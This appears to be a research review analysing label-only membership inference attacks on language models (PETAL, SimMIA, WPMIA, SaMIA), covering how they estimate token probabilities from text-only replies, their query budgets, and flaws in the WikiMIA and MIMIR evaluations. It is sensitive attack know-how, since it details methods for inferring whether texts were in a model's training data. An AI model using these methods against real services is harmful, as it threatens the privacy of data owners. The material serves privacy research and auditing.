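Suppose a base model gives "seven" a probability of 0.4 after "The ferry left at" and gives "noon" 0.2. Tuning changes these to 0.95 and 0.01. An attacker scoring a text that has "noon" in that position receives "seven" from both models. With a similarity of 0.6, Pythia's line gives a log-probability of −2.53 in both cases. The true values are −1.61 for the base model and −4.61 for the tuned one, so the estimate is 0.92 too low for the base model and 2.08 too high for the tuned one.

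When the tuned model predicts a token correctly, the estimate is too low instead of too high. If the text has "seven", the tuned model's real log-probability is −0.05 and the estimate is −0.65. Suppose the tuned model predicts 40% of a text's tokens correctly and every position behaves like this one. The real perplexity is then about 16, while the estimate is 5.9. Texts with more correct predictions still have lower real and estimated perplexities, so the estimates rank the texts correctly even though their values are badly wrong.

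Yi and Li instruct chat models to return punctuation or one whole word, which can also cause errors. If the text so far ends in "yester" and the next token is "day", a model that follows the instruction can return "day" only if it treats the fragment as a word. If it doesn't, the similarity may be low even though "day" was almost certain to come next in running text.

LLaMA-Doctor provides the best evidence that instruction tuning does not ruin the ranking, because its developer started from an instruction-tuned model. PETAL's attack on it worked as well as attacks that use the real probabilities, apparently with a base model as the surrogate. The AUC on GPT-5-Chat also supports this conclusion. However, neither result measures bias, and LLaMA-Doctor was further trained on the texts that the attack had to identify, which may have outweighed any harm from instruction tuning.

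A test on GPT-4.1 mini suggests that similarity scores capture only part of the information in a tuned model's probabilities. When Yi and Li weighted SimMIA's similarity scores using the log-probabilities that OpenAI's interface returned for generated tokens, the AUC rose from 0.870 to 0.937. PETAL probably misses at least as much of this information, because it uses one reply where SimMIA samples several per position.

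An attacker can reduce the mismatch by fitting the line on an open chat model, using the same instruction that the target will receive. The open model's tuning is broadly similar to the target's, and its real probabilities are visible. Fitting lines to the base and tuned versions of one open model on the same texts would show how much tuning matters. The lines for Pythia-2.8B, phi-2 and gemma-2-2B differ by 0.21 in slope and 0.08 in intercept. If the base and tuned lines differed by more than that, tuning would matter more than the choice among these base models.

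### Prose, code and LaTeX

MIMIR can be used to compare kinds of text on the same target. Its seven parts are scientific papers from arXiv, computer-generated mathematics problems (DM Mathematics), code from GitHub, Hacker News forum posts, general web pages (Pile-CC), biomedical papers from PubMed Central, and Wikipedia articles. The table gives AUCs for Pythia-6.9B. The "share kept" is PETAL's lead over guessing divided by the lead obtained with real probabilities. It is only a rough guide, especially for web pages, where even the real probabilities barely beat guessing.

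| Text | He and colleagues: real | He and colleagues: PETAL | Share kept | Yi and Li: real | Yi and Li: PETAL | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.66 | 0.58 | 50% | 0.784 | 0.724 | 79% |
| DM Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.85 | 97% | 0.929 | 0.868 | 86% |
| GitHub | 0.88 | 0.87 | 97% | 0.879 | 0.713 | 56% |
| Hacker News | 0.60 | 0.58 | 80% | 0.607 | 0.584 | 79% |
| Pile-CC | 0.54 | 0.54 | 100% | 0.570 | 0.554 | 77% |
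| PubMed Central | 0.70 | 0.66 | 80% | 0.776 | 0.734 | 85% |
| Wikipedia | 0.64 | 0.61 | 79% | 0.664 | 0.636 | 83% |

The two groups' results agree closely on forum posts, biomedical papers and encyclopedia articles, even though Yi and Li used a different version of MIMIR and a different text length. PETAL keeps about 80% of the lead on these texts. The statement by He and colleagues that PETAL's AUC is within 0.03 of the attack with real probabilities is true of their averages, but PETAL trails by 0.04 on biomedical papers and by 0.08 on arXiv.

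With the same target model, PETAL matched attacks that use the real probabilities on WikiMIA but did worse than them on MIMIR's Wikipedia articles. The surrogate's own score may help PETAL on WikiMIA, but it should help less on MIMIR, where members and non-members come from the same collection.

The results disagree most on GitHub code, where He and colleagues found almost no loss but the re-run shows a gap of 0.166. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the gap in the re-run is between 0.15 and 0.17 for all four sizes of Pythia. Deduplication of the training data doesn't explain it either, because PETAL's AUC on GitHub changed by no more than 0.01 when He and colleagues tested models trained on deduplicated data.

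Text length is a more plausible cause. He and colleagues cut every text to 32 words, and a code file often opens with a licence notice or comments in ordinary English, so their extracts may contain little code. Longer extracts contain more brackets, variable names and indentation. If the researchers cut the texts by splitting them at whitespace and rejoining the words with spaces, they also removed the line breaks and indentation.

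The embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is poorly suited to such tokens because it converts text to lower case and discards white space before it computes a vector. "String" and "string" therefore have a similarity of 1, although they can mean different things in a program. A line break and a row of eight spaces also get identical vectors, so PETAL can treat a wrong prediction as an exact match in Python, where indentation determines which commands belong together.

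In tests by He and colleagues, PETAL did worse on arXiv papers than every attack that used real probabilities. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 6.4% of the members, while the perplexity attack caught 10.4%. The researchers suspect that the LaTeX source code and special characters in these papers are the cause. GPT-2 xl may not predict meaningful tokens after a prefix full of markup, and the line fitted to its predictions would then be poor.

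This explanation attributes the problem to the surrogate, so it works only if each text gets its own line. It also doesn't explain why code did so much better in the same tests. Rerunning the arXiv texts with a surrogate trained on LaTeX, such as Pythia-2.8B, would show whether GPT-2 xl is responsible. If the gap remained, the similarity scores would be the more likely cause.

The published coefficients come from WikiMIA and may not fit code or LaTeX, so they need checking before use there. Fitting a separate line for each text adapts to the kind of text automatically, since the surrogate reads that text. An attacker who prefers a shared line can get part of this benefit by fitting one line to code and another to prose.

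### Why closeness in meaning fails for numbers

Embedding models learn from the contexts words appear in, and most numbers appear in similar contexts. For example, "The ferry left at 7" and "The ferry left at 8" are equally ordinary sentences, so "7" and "8" tend to get similar vectors.

Suppose the similarity between two digits is 0.8. Whenever the model predicts one and the text has the other, Pythia's line gives the true token a log-probability of −1.47, or a probability of 0.23. If the digit is arbitrary, as in a phone number, each of the ten digits has a real probability of about 0.1, so the estimate is about 2.3 times the real value. If the digit is the answer to a sum that the model can do, a wrong digit in the text may have a real probability of 0.001, and the estimate is 230 times the real value.

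Like Niu and colleagues, Yi and Li require exact matches for numbers in the mathematics problems. Their attack, SimMIA, reached an AUC of 0.913 on these problems with Pythia-6.9B, compared with 0.868 for PETAL. The two attacks differ in many other ways, so exact matching may account for only part of the higher AUC.

PETAL still ranks these texts well, probably because the problems also contain words and because correct predictions of numbers still count as exact matches. The loss in accuracy is clearer at the strict threshold. In He and colleagues' tests on Pythia-6.9B, PETAL identified 29.2% of the members at 1% FPR, compared with 42.7% for the real probabilities, although the AUCs differed by only 0.01. However, this part of MIMIR is small. Niu and colleagues count 178 texts in the version they used. With about 89 non-members, a 1% limit allows no false positives, so the comparison depends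 heavily on the highest-scoring non-member.

Exact matching doesn't fit directly into PETAL's formula if the attacker takes logarithms, because a mismatch would have a similarity of 0, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined. An attacker could calculate two averages on the surrogate, one for numbers it predicted correctly and one for numbers it got wrong, and use these as the estimates for the target. This would stop "8" from looking probable because the model predicted "7", but it would still give an arbitrary digit in a phone number the same estimate as a wrong answer to a sum.

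## Estimating the same probabilities by repeated sampling

PETAL collects one reply per position and needs a surrogate model to estimate a probability from it. An attacker can avoid the surrogate by using Monte Carlo estimation, which means sending the same prefix many times and counting how often the reply begins with the true next token. If 19 of 100 replies to "The ferry left at" begin with "noon", the estimated probability of "noon" is 0.19.

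Counting works only if the service picks tokens at random from the model's own distribution. Under greedy search, all 100 replies would be "seven", and the attacker would learn nothing from the last 99. Nucleus sampling never returns the tokens it cuts off, so their counts stay at zero. A low temperature also distorts the counts by favouring probable tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, a token twice as probable as another appears four times as often. PETAL, by contrast, works best with greedy search.

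### How many replies it takes

If the true token has probability $p$ and appears in $k$ of $M$ replies, the estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat p=\frac{k}{M},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat p)=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}$$

The estimate is right on average, and quadrupling the number of replies halves its standard error. But perplexity depends on the logarithms of the probabilities, so the attacker needs an error that is small relative to $p$, which is much harder to get for an improbable token. Such a token may not appear in any of the $M$ replies, which happens with probability $(1-p)^M$.

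| True probability | Standard error as a share of p, 100 replies | Missed by 10 replies | Missed by 100 replies | Missed by 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 11% | almost never | almost never |
| 0.1 | 30% | 35% | almost never | almost never |
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 37% | almost never |
| 0.001 | 316% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

It takes about 300 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing a token with a probability of 0.01 even once.

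A token that never appears in the sampled replies has an estimated probability of zero, which has no logarithm, so the attacker has to substitute another value. Niu and colleagues add 0.00000001 to every estimate. With 100 replies, a missed token then gets a log-probability of −18.4, while a token that appears once gets −4.6. For a token with a real probability of 0.01, the estimated log-probabilities average −9.4, compared with a real value of −4.6. Adding 0.5 to the token's count and 1 to the number of replies instead brings the average to −4.4. Yi and Li use Laplace smoothing, which also adds to the counts, in the version of their attack that counts exact matches.

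Adding half a reply to the count fails for rarer words. If a word's real probability is 0.0001, 100 replies miss it 99% of the time, and the estimated log probability is then −5.3 instead of −9.2. No other substitute for the zero count can fix this, because the replies look the same whether the probability is 0.0001 or 0.00001. PETAL at least gives different estimates to a near-synonym and an unrelated word when neither appears in the replies.

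Counting does much better on tokens the model predicts well, where PETAL gives every exact match the same estimate. With 100 replies, an attacker can easily tell a token with a probability of 0.99 from one with 0.2. The typical error in the log-probability is 0.01 for the first and 0.2 for the second.

Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, work out how many replies are enough for a related task, deciding whether a particular model wrote a text. They estimate the text's log-perplexity from $m$ samples per token and prove that their test keeps its error guarantees if

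$$m\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text, $\varepsilon$ is the largest allowed difference between an estimated probability and the real one, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that sampling exceeds this limit. The number of samples hardly depends on text length, but halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples it. The proof also requires $\varepsilon$ to be no larger than one divided by twice the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 32,000, a text of 128 tokens and a risk of 5%, this requires more than 17 billion samples per token.

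The formula gives a number of samples that is guaranteed to be enough, but far fewer worked in practice. In Radvand and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 samples per token did nearly as well as the exact probabilities in most settings. Text generated by a model consists mostly of tokens to which the model gave a high probability. Human-written text probably contains more of the rare tokens that sampling misses, so 1,000 samples may still be too few for membership inference.

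### A test that needs only the right order

Some tests can tolerate very rough estimates. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that the developer of an open model can use to prove that someone else's service runs on that model or a fine-tuned version of it. The test relies on a model memorizing texts from late in its training slightly better than texts from early on. The developer takes a random sample of the training texts, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and checks whether the later texts tend to be more probable.

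They measure this with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, so the estimated log-probabilities can all be too high or too low as long as they rank the texts roughly correctly. The correlation is typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. Kuditipudi and colleagues used up to a million sequences of 64 tokens from the training data of the Pythia and OLMo models. With real probabilities, they got p-values below 0.0001 for all 12 fine-tuned OLMo models they tested. The test also gave strong evidence that Pythia-2.8B-deduped was trained on the version of its dataset that still contains duplicates, contrary to its documentation.

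They then simulated a service that returns only the next token and still got low p-values, even when they estimated each probability from a single query. A count based on one reply can only be 0 or 1, which gives very little information about any single token, but most of the random error cancels out over millions of tokens.

Bad estimates can't cause false accusations against a service more often than the p-value allows. The developer shuffled the training texts at random, so a text's position in the order is unrelated to how hard the text is to predict or how badly the attacker estimates its probability. Membership inference lacks this protection, so if estimates for one kind of text are consistently too high, the attacker will mistake those texts for members.

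The test still requires many queries. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 sequences for the fine-tuned Pythia models. Sampling one reply per position in those sequences would take 6.3 million queries.

### From exact matches to similarity

Three attacks on text-only services replace the exact count with something less strict. SaMIA averages how much its sampled continuations overlap with the real second half of the text:

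$$\mathrm{SaMIA}(x)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{ROUGE}_N(\text{continuation}_j,\ \text{real second half})$$

ROUGE-N is the share of the N-word sequences in the real text that also occur in the continuation. If the real text ends "at noon yesterday" and the model writes "at seven yesterday", ROUGE-1 is 2/3 because two of the three words match, and ROUGE-2 is 0 because no pair of neighbouring words does. The score covers the whole continuation, so an attacker can't calculate each word's probability or a perplexity from it.

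SimMIA and WPMIA, the attacks by Yi and Li and Niu and colleagues, sample one word at a time after each real prefix. SimMIA gives every sampled word $w_j$ a score based on its similarity to the true word $t$ and averages the scores:

$$s(t)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\cos(e(t),e(w_j))+1}{2}$$

An exact match scores 1, but an unrelated word, with a cosine of 0, still scores 0.5. The average is therefore a poor measure of how improbable a word is. If all the other replies are unrelated to the true word, a probability of 0.01 gives an average of 0.505, and a probability of 0.001 gives 0.5005.

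WPMIA uses the exponential kernel $K$ described earlier. With the temperature $\tau$ set to 0.2, a word with a similarity of 0.6 counts as 0.135 and an unrelated word as only 0.0067. With enough replies, the average approaches

$$p(t)+\sum_{w\ne t}p(w)\,K(t,w)$$

where $p(w)$ is the model's probability for the word $w$. The sum is the upward bias that more replies can't remove. The table shows the values that the three estimators approach in two invented cases. In both, "seven" has a similarity of 0.6 to "noon", and the remaining words are unrelated to it.

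| | "noon" 0.2, "seven" 0.4, others 0.4 | "noon" 0.001, "seven" 0.599, others 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact counting | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Average similarity (SimMIA) | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Kernel (WPMIA) | 0.257 | 0.085 |

The kernel estimate is slightly too high in the first case but 85 times too high in the second. Nearly all of the second estimate comes from "seven". PETAL would estimate about 0.08 in both cases if the service returned "seven". So for an improbable word, the kernel estimate depends on similarity almost as much as PETAL's does.

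The kernel estimates for all the words in the vocabulary also add up to more than one. Each reply contributes 1 to the word it matches and a little to every other word, so the total approaches

$$\sum_t \hat p(t)\;\to\;1+\sum_w p(w)\sum_{t\ne w}K(t,w)$$

If the vocabulary has 32,000 unrelated words, the estimates add up to about 217. With $\tau$ at 0.1, the value Niu and colleagues used for commercial models, the total falls to about 2.5. An attacker who knew the vocabulary could divide each estimate by the total, but sampling one word would still add to the estimates for similar words.

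In return, the attacker gets less random error. A word with a probability of 0.01 is missing from all ten replies about nine times out of ten, so an exact count jumps between 0 and 0.1. The kernel never falls to zero, so a word unrelated to every reply gets a log-probability of −5, compared with −18.4 from exact counting with the tiny constant. This is useful for ranking texts from few replies, but it also means that the attacker can't recognise a very improbable word.

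### What the added prefixes contribute

SimMIA and WPMIA also change the input. Before each prefix, the attacker places several other texts that are known, or believed, to be non-members. This idea comes from ReCaLL, an attack by Xie and colleagues that uses real probabilities. They found that non-member text placed in front of a member lowers its log-probability more than it lowers a non-member's. WPMIA makes a third set of queries with known members in front and combines the three estimated mean log-probabilities:

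$$S=\frac{L_{\text{non-member}}-L_{\text{member}}}{L_{\text{plain}}}$$

Suppose a member has a mean log-probability of −3.0 on its own, −3.4 after non-member texts and −2.9 after member texts. Its score is (−3.4 − (−2.9)) / −3.0, or 0.17. A non-member with corresponding values of −3.0, −3.1 and −3.0 scores 0.03.

Niu and colleagues tested three estimators with and without these additions, using Pythia-6.9B and WikiMIA. The AUCs below are averages over the three text lengths.

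| Estimator | Nothing added | Non-members in front | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counting | 0.610 | 0.718 | 0.790 |
| Average similarity | 0.576 | 0.719 | 0.812 |
| Kernel | 0.587 | 0.763 | 0.853 |

Most of WPMIA's success comes from the added texts, which raise the kernel version's AUC by 0.266. With both kinds of added text, switching from exact counting to the kernel raises the AUC by 0.063. Without them, the kernel does slightly worse than exact counting. The kernel may help only with the added texts because they turn the score into a difference between two estimates for the same words. Part of the kernel's bias then cancels out, while a word that appears in only one set of replies can still badly distort an exact count.

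Yi and Li found the same pattern in SimMIA. When they removed the comparison with non-member texts, its AUC fell from 0.701 to 0.574 at 32 words, from 0.754 to 0.537 at 64 and from 0.732 to 0.570 at 128.

The attack's accuracy also depends on whether the attacker averages the estimates before dividing them. When Niu and colleagues divided the log-probabilities word by word instead of averaging over the text first, the AUC of the version with only non-members in front fell from 0.755 to 0.520 on 32-word texts. Words that the model predicts almost perfectly cause this drop. If the added texts lower such a word's probability from 0.99 to 0.9, its log-probability becomes more than ten times as large in magnitude, and this one ratio can outweigh all the others. SimMIA can divide word by word because its similarity scores rarely come close to zero.

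The added texts have to resemble the text being tested, and the attacker has to know which of them are members. Niu and colleagues varied both conditions on 32-word texts, with seven members and seven non-members placed before each one.

| Texts placed in front | AUC |
|---|---|
| Correct labels, from WikiMIA | 0.848 |
| One text from each group swapped | 0.798 |
| Three texts from each group swapped | 0.487 |
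| Correct labels, but GitHub code | 0.565 |
| Synthetic texts | 0.753 |

In the synthetic version, the non-members are passages that a language model writes to resemble the target text, and the members are the target model's completions of descriptions of well-known events. An attacker with no confirmed examples of either can therefore still get much of the gain.

However, the gain may have little to do with memorisation. WikiMIA's non-members describe more recent events, so placing some of them in front of a prefix could make other non-members easier to predict, whether or not the model saw them in training.

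Yi and Li's results for ReCaLL support this explanation, and estimation errors can't affect them because ReCaLL uses real probabilities. On Pythia-6.9B and 32-word WikiMIA texts, adding non-members raised the AUC from 0.635 to 0.861. On MIMIR, where members and non-members come from the same collections, ReCaLL's average AUC on a Pythia model of the same size was 0.732, slightly below the 0.744 of plain log-probabilities. The full WPMIA score is therefore a poor measure of how well the kernel estimates probabilities, and a comparison with PETAL should leave out the added texts.

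### The estimators on their own

The next table does this for Pythia-6.9B and WikiMIA. The sampling methods use 100 replies per word.

| Length in words | Real probabilities | PETAL | Exact counting | Kernel | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.635 | 0.628 | 0.599 | 0.588 | 0.579 |
| 64 | 0.600 | 0.607 | 0.580 | 0.554 | 0.549 |
| 128 | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.651 | 0.620 | 0.599 |

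PETAL does at least as well as exact counting at every length, using one reply per position instead of 100. Its AUC is higher by 0.029 at 32 words and 0.027 at 64, but by almost nothing at 128. The standard error of a single AUC is about 0.02 for the shortest texts and 0.035 for the longest.

The numbers come from two papers. Yi and Li ran PETAL and the attack that uses real probabilities, and Niu and colleagues ran the three sampling methods. Each group set aside a few texts to place in front of the prefixes, so the two test sets differ slightly. The units differ too, because PETAL scores tokens and the sampling methods score words.

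PETAL may also benefit from the surrogate's own score for each text, whereas the sampling methods use only the target's replies. This table therefore doesn't show that one similarity score is more informative than 100 samples.

The heavy penalty for missed words may also put exact counting at a disadvantage. If the penalty for a missed word is 13.8 larger than for a word seen once, a text's score is close to a count of its missed words. A smaller penalty might rank the texts better, and testing one would require no new queries.

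Comparing both kinds of estimate with the real probabilities from an open model such as Pythia-6.9B would show at which probabilities counting is more accurate than PETAL, and how many replies it needs. The best method may be to use counts for words that appear in the replies and a line fitted on a surrogate for words that don't.

### Comparing the budgets

The next table gives the number of requests for one 32-word text if the attacker scores every word but the first. It assumes 100 replies per word for the sampling methods and seven added 32-word texts. PETAL works with tokens, but the table counts its input in words to make the rows comparable.

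| Method | Requests | Words sent |
|---|---|---|
| PETAL | 31 | 496 |
| Exact counting | 3,100 | 49,600 |
| SimMIA | 6,200 | 793,600 |
| WPMIA | 9,300 | 1,537,600 |

WPMIA needs 300 times as many requests as PETAL. It also needs about 3,100 times as much input, because it resends the added texts with every request. If the service can return several independent replies to one request, the attacker sends each prefix only once and avoids most of this input.

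Fewer replies weaken the sampling attacks. Niu and colleagues ran WPMIA on the 32-word texts five times at each of several sample sizes. The average AUC was 0.683 with 10 replies per word, 0.809 with 50 and 0.845 with 100, and it rose little after about 70. These figures include the added texts. Neither group reports how the plain count improves with more replies, so it isn't clear how many replies the plain count would need to match PETAL.

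Niu and colleagues also compared the three sampling attacks at equal numbers of generated tokens. At about 6,300 tokens per text, WPMIA sampled 20 replies per word, SimMIA 30 replies and SaMIA 10 continuations. The AUCs were 0.813 for WPMIA, 0.700 for SimMIA and 0.513 for SaMIA.

WPMIA's figure doesn't fit the repeated runs, in which 20 replies per word gave an average AUC of 0.718 with a standard deviation of only 0.01. Niu and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the lower value is right, WPMIA's lead over SimMIA at this budget shrinks from 0.11 to about 0.02. The two sets of figures differ much less at larger budgets.

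The comparison also overstates how many tokens SaMIA needs. Each of its continuations ran to about 630 tokens, although the real second half of the text has only 16 words. An attacker who stopped each continuation at 30 tokens could collect about 210 of them with the same total number of tokens. The extra continuations might not help much, because SaMIA stopped improving after 10 in Yi and Li's tests.

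## What the estimates achieve in membership inference tests

He et al. judge PETAL by how well its estimated perplexities separate members from non-members on two benchmarks, WikiMIA and MIMIR, which define members differently.

WikiMIA, which Shi and colleagues introduced, uses dates to label Wikipedia texts about events as members or non-members of a model's training data. A text about an event that happened after the model's release is a non-member, because it can't have been in the training data. A text about an earlier event counts as a member, because developers normally train on Wikipedia. Researchers can therefore use WikiMIA on any model whose training data has a known cut-off date, even if they can't see that data.

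MIMIR, by Duan and colleagues, takes its members and non-members from the training and test portions of the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection of text. The two groups should match in date, topic and style, which makes them harder to tell apart. But MIMIR works only for models trained on the Pile, so He and colleagues used it only on Pythia models.

### PETAL beside other attacks

The table shows AUCs on the 32-word WikiMIA texts. The first five attacks use the real probabilities. The three perturbation attacks and PETAL use only the text the model returns.

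| Attack | Pythia-6.9B | OPT-6.7B | LLaMA2-13B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity minus GPT-2 xl's (reference attack) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Perplexity and compressed size | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity and altered copies (neighbourhood attack) | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Perturbation: replaced words | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
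| Perturbation: swapped words | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Perturbation: translated and back | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| PETAL | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

PETAL's AUC is always within 0.01 of real perplexity's, while the perturbation attacks do no better than guessing. On MIMIR, PETAL falls slightly behind. The next table gives averages over the benchmark's seven kinds of text, with Pythia-6.9B as the target.

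| Attack | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 16.9% |
| Reference attack | 0.62 | 9.4% |
| Perplexity and compressed size | 0.68 | 15.0% |
| Neighbourhood attack | 0.65 | 8.1% |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.64 | 8.3% |
| Perturbation attacks | 0.54 to 0.55 | 4.6% to 6.2% |
| PETAL | 0.67 | 14.4% |

He et al. call PETAL's results at a low false positive rate a breakthrough, because earlier researchers had doubted that an attack without probabilities could identify many members at such a rate. They conclude that pre-trained models face "an equal level of privacy threat" when they return only text.

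However, computer code and mathematics problems account for most of the 14.4%. Without them, PETAL and real perplexity each catch about 5.4% of members on average, and the perturbation attacks catch about 2%. The published percentages for the other five kinds of text come in steps of 0.4 points, which implies about 250 members in each. PETAL would then catch 13 or 14 members and wrongly flag two non-members. The threat is about the same with or without access to the probabilities, and for ordinary prose it is small.

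### Why perturbing the text fails

Perturbation attacks come from work on classifiers. A classifier divides its possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and training tends to push the boundaries away from the training examples. A photograph of a cat from the training set may therefore keep the label "cat" under more added noise than a new photograph would. Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that an attacker can use this difference to identify members without seeing any scores.

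Tang and colleagues adapted the idea to language models fine-tuned to summarise text. The attacker sends the opening of a text, then several altered versions of that opening, and measures how similar each continuation is to the real one. If the model was trained on the text, its continuations should stay close to the real one despite the changes.

He and colleagues tested three kinds of alteration, with three altered openings per text. In the first, they swapped 15% of the words with their neighbours, so "The ferry left at noon" might become "The left ferry at noon". In the second, they hid 15% of the words and let BERT-large, an older language model, fill the gaps. In the third, they translated the opening into another language and back. They also tried openings ranging from 10% to 90% of the text and reported the best result, which gave these attacks an advantage.

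They attribute the failure to pre-training, in which a large model sees most texts only a few times and so ends up almost as robust on new text as on its training text. Replacing one word in seven is too crude to reveal such a small difference. Changing the numbers that represent each word inside the model would allow much finer alterations, but requires access to the model's parameters.

This explanation is plausible, but other results in the same paper suggest it is incomplete. If too little exposure were the only problem, the attacks should work on fine-tuned models, where real perplexity separates members from non-members well. But they reached AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.65 on LLaMA-Doctor, compared with 0.86 for real perplexity, and 0.49 to 0.50 on OPT-History, compared with 0.75.

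The way He and colleagues scored the attacks may be partly responsible. Tang and colleagues fed the similarities into a classifier trained with shadow models. He and colleagues considered shadow models unrealistic for pre-trained targets, so they averaged the similarities and applied a threshold. The average mainly reflects how well the model continues the text, and whole continuations are a poor signal because their errors accumulate. It doesn't measure robustness directly. If one text's similarity falls from 0.8 to 0.4 after alteration and another's stays at 0.6, both average 0.6, although only the second was robust.

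The attacks did work on MIMIR's computer code, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.78 on Pythia-6.9B. He et al. think that models are especially uncertain about unseen code, so alterations disturb it more. But if the score mostly measures how well the model continues a text, the attacks may have worked because the code in the training portion is easier to continue.

### What "comparable" means

He et al. call PETAL comparable to the attacks that use real probabilities if it beats at least two of the five. They chose this rule because no single attack was best everywhere. For Pythia-6.9B on WikiMIA, PETAL's rounded AUC is higher than only the reference attack's and equal to those of two others, so PETAL meets the rule only if its unrounded AUC is higher than at least one of those two. For the other three models, its rounded AUC is higher than those of two or three attacks.

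The rule is easy to meet because some of the five attacks hardly work. The reference attack never does better than guessing on WikiMIA, so any attack with an AUC above 0.5 beats it and has one of the two wins it needs. At the strict threshold, even guessing can meet the rule.

| Attack | Pythia-6.9B | OPT-6.7B | LLaMA2-13B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6.2% | 3.4% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
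| Reference attack | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perplexity and compressed size | 4.9% | 3.4% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| Neighbourhood attack | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| Min-K% Prob | 8.8% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| PETAL | 4.9% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Guessing beats two of the five attacks on OPT-6.7B and three on LLaMA2-13B, so it would count as comparable on both models.

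He et al. name scientific papers from arXiv as the only kind of text on which PETAL fails the test, but their figures show that it also fails on biomedical papers with the smallest Pythia model. There, PETAL's AUC of 0.64 beats only Min-K% Prob, at 0.58, while the other four attacks score between 0.67 and 0.73.

Comparing PETAL with the perplexity attack alone is more informative, because PETAL tries to estimate perplexity. But two attacks can have the same AUC and pick out different texts. On Pythia-6.9B, the attack using real perplexity identified about 24 WikiMIA members at the strict threshold, and PETAL identified about 19. If PETAL's estimates are good, most of the 19 should also be among the 24, but He et al. don't report the overlap.

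### When the date gives the answer away

The members and non-members in WikiMIA also differ in age. A model whose training data ends in 2021 will probably predict a text about a 2023 election poorly, because its training data doesn't include the candidates or the result. It will predict a text about a 2015 election better, even if that text was not in its training data, because other accounts of the same election were. Perplexity can therefore separate the two groups even if the model has not memorised any of the texts.

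A model that has read about the 2015 election will often predict the right names, and these exact matches also raise PETAL's estimated probabilities. PETAL and real perplexity could both reach 0.64 by detecting which events the model knows about. In that case, the score would show that PETAL's estimates contain some information about how predictable a text is, but not that they can detect the much fainter effect of training on that text.

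An attacker may be able to tell members from non-members without using the model. If the non-members mention recent years and recently famous people, a program that only counts words can learn to recognise them. *Hey, That's My Data!* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a different kind of attack, cites Das, Zhang and Tramèr and Meeus and colleagues for the finding that simple classifiers can exploit such biases. Das and colleagues state their conclusion in their title, *Blind baselines beat membership inference attacks for foundation models* (2024). Xiong and colleagues add that AUCs fall considerably when researchers repeat the tests on Pythia models with random splits of the Pile.

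He and colleagues know about the criticism and reply that telling members from later non-members has practical uses. They report results on both benchmarks. Their reply is hard to accept for the uses they have in mind. A novelist who suspects that a developer trained on her 2015 book already knows the book is older than the model. She needs to know whether the developer used it, and a score that mostly reflects a text's age would flag her book whichever developer's model she tested.

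MIMIR should avoid this problem, so PETAL's 0.67 there is better evidence than its 0.64 on WikiMIA. But MIMIR's members and non-members may not match perfectly either. On mathematics problems, the AUC of real perplexity falls from 0.91 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.86 for the largest of the four. He and colleagues point out that larger models memorise more, so an AUC based on memorisation should rise with size. On code, even the smallest model reaches 0.84, although developers train on most texts only a few times. Unusual non-members could explain both results. For example, discarding test texts that share many phrases with the training texts would leave non-members that are harder for any model to predict.

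With code and mathematics excluded, PETAL's average AUC on Pythia-6.9B is 0.59, compared with 0.63 for real perplexity. These averages probably better reflect how well the attacks work on ordinary prose.

A later test gives lower figures but is hard to interpret. *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) turned WikiMIA into questions and answers, fine-tuned three models on the members and reported AUCs of 0.52 to 0.56 for PETAL. Perplexity computed from the models' real token probabilities got 0.50 to 0.62. Min-K% Prob reached about 0.85 on the same models, which is surprising because it uses the same probabilities as perplexity. The answers can also be very short, such as "Paris", which gives PETAL few tokens to average, so the result is weak evidence of how PETAL performs on longer passages.

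### Ranking texts by the surrogate alone

If He and colleagues fitted a separate line to each text, PETAL's estimates start from the score of the surrogate, GPT-2 xl. If GPT-2 xl predicts WikiMIA's older events more easily than its newer ones, that difference would carry over into PETAL's estimates, regardless of what the target's training data contained.

A simple control would measure this effect by ranking the texts by GPT-2 xl's log-probabilities alone, with no queries to the target, and calculating the AUC. If the AUC is about 0.5, PETAL's 0.64 must come from the target's replies. If it is about 0.64, PETAL's success on WikiMIA is no evidence that its estimates reflect the target at all.

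He et al. do not report this ranking. The nearest substitute is their reference attack, which subtracts the target's perplexity from that of the same GPT-2 xl. Its AUC on Pythia-6.9B was 0.50. If the differences are spread symmetrically in both groups, this means that members and non-members have the same average difference, so GPT-2 xl's average perplexity must be lower on members by about as much as Pythia's is.

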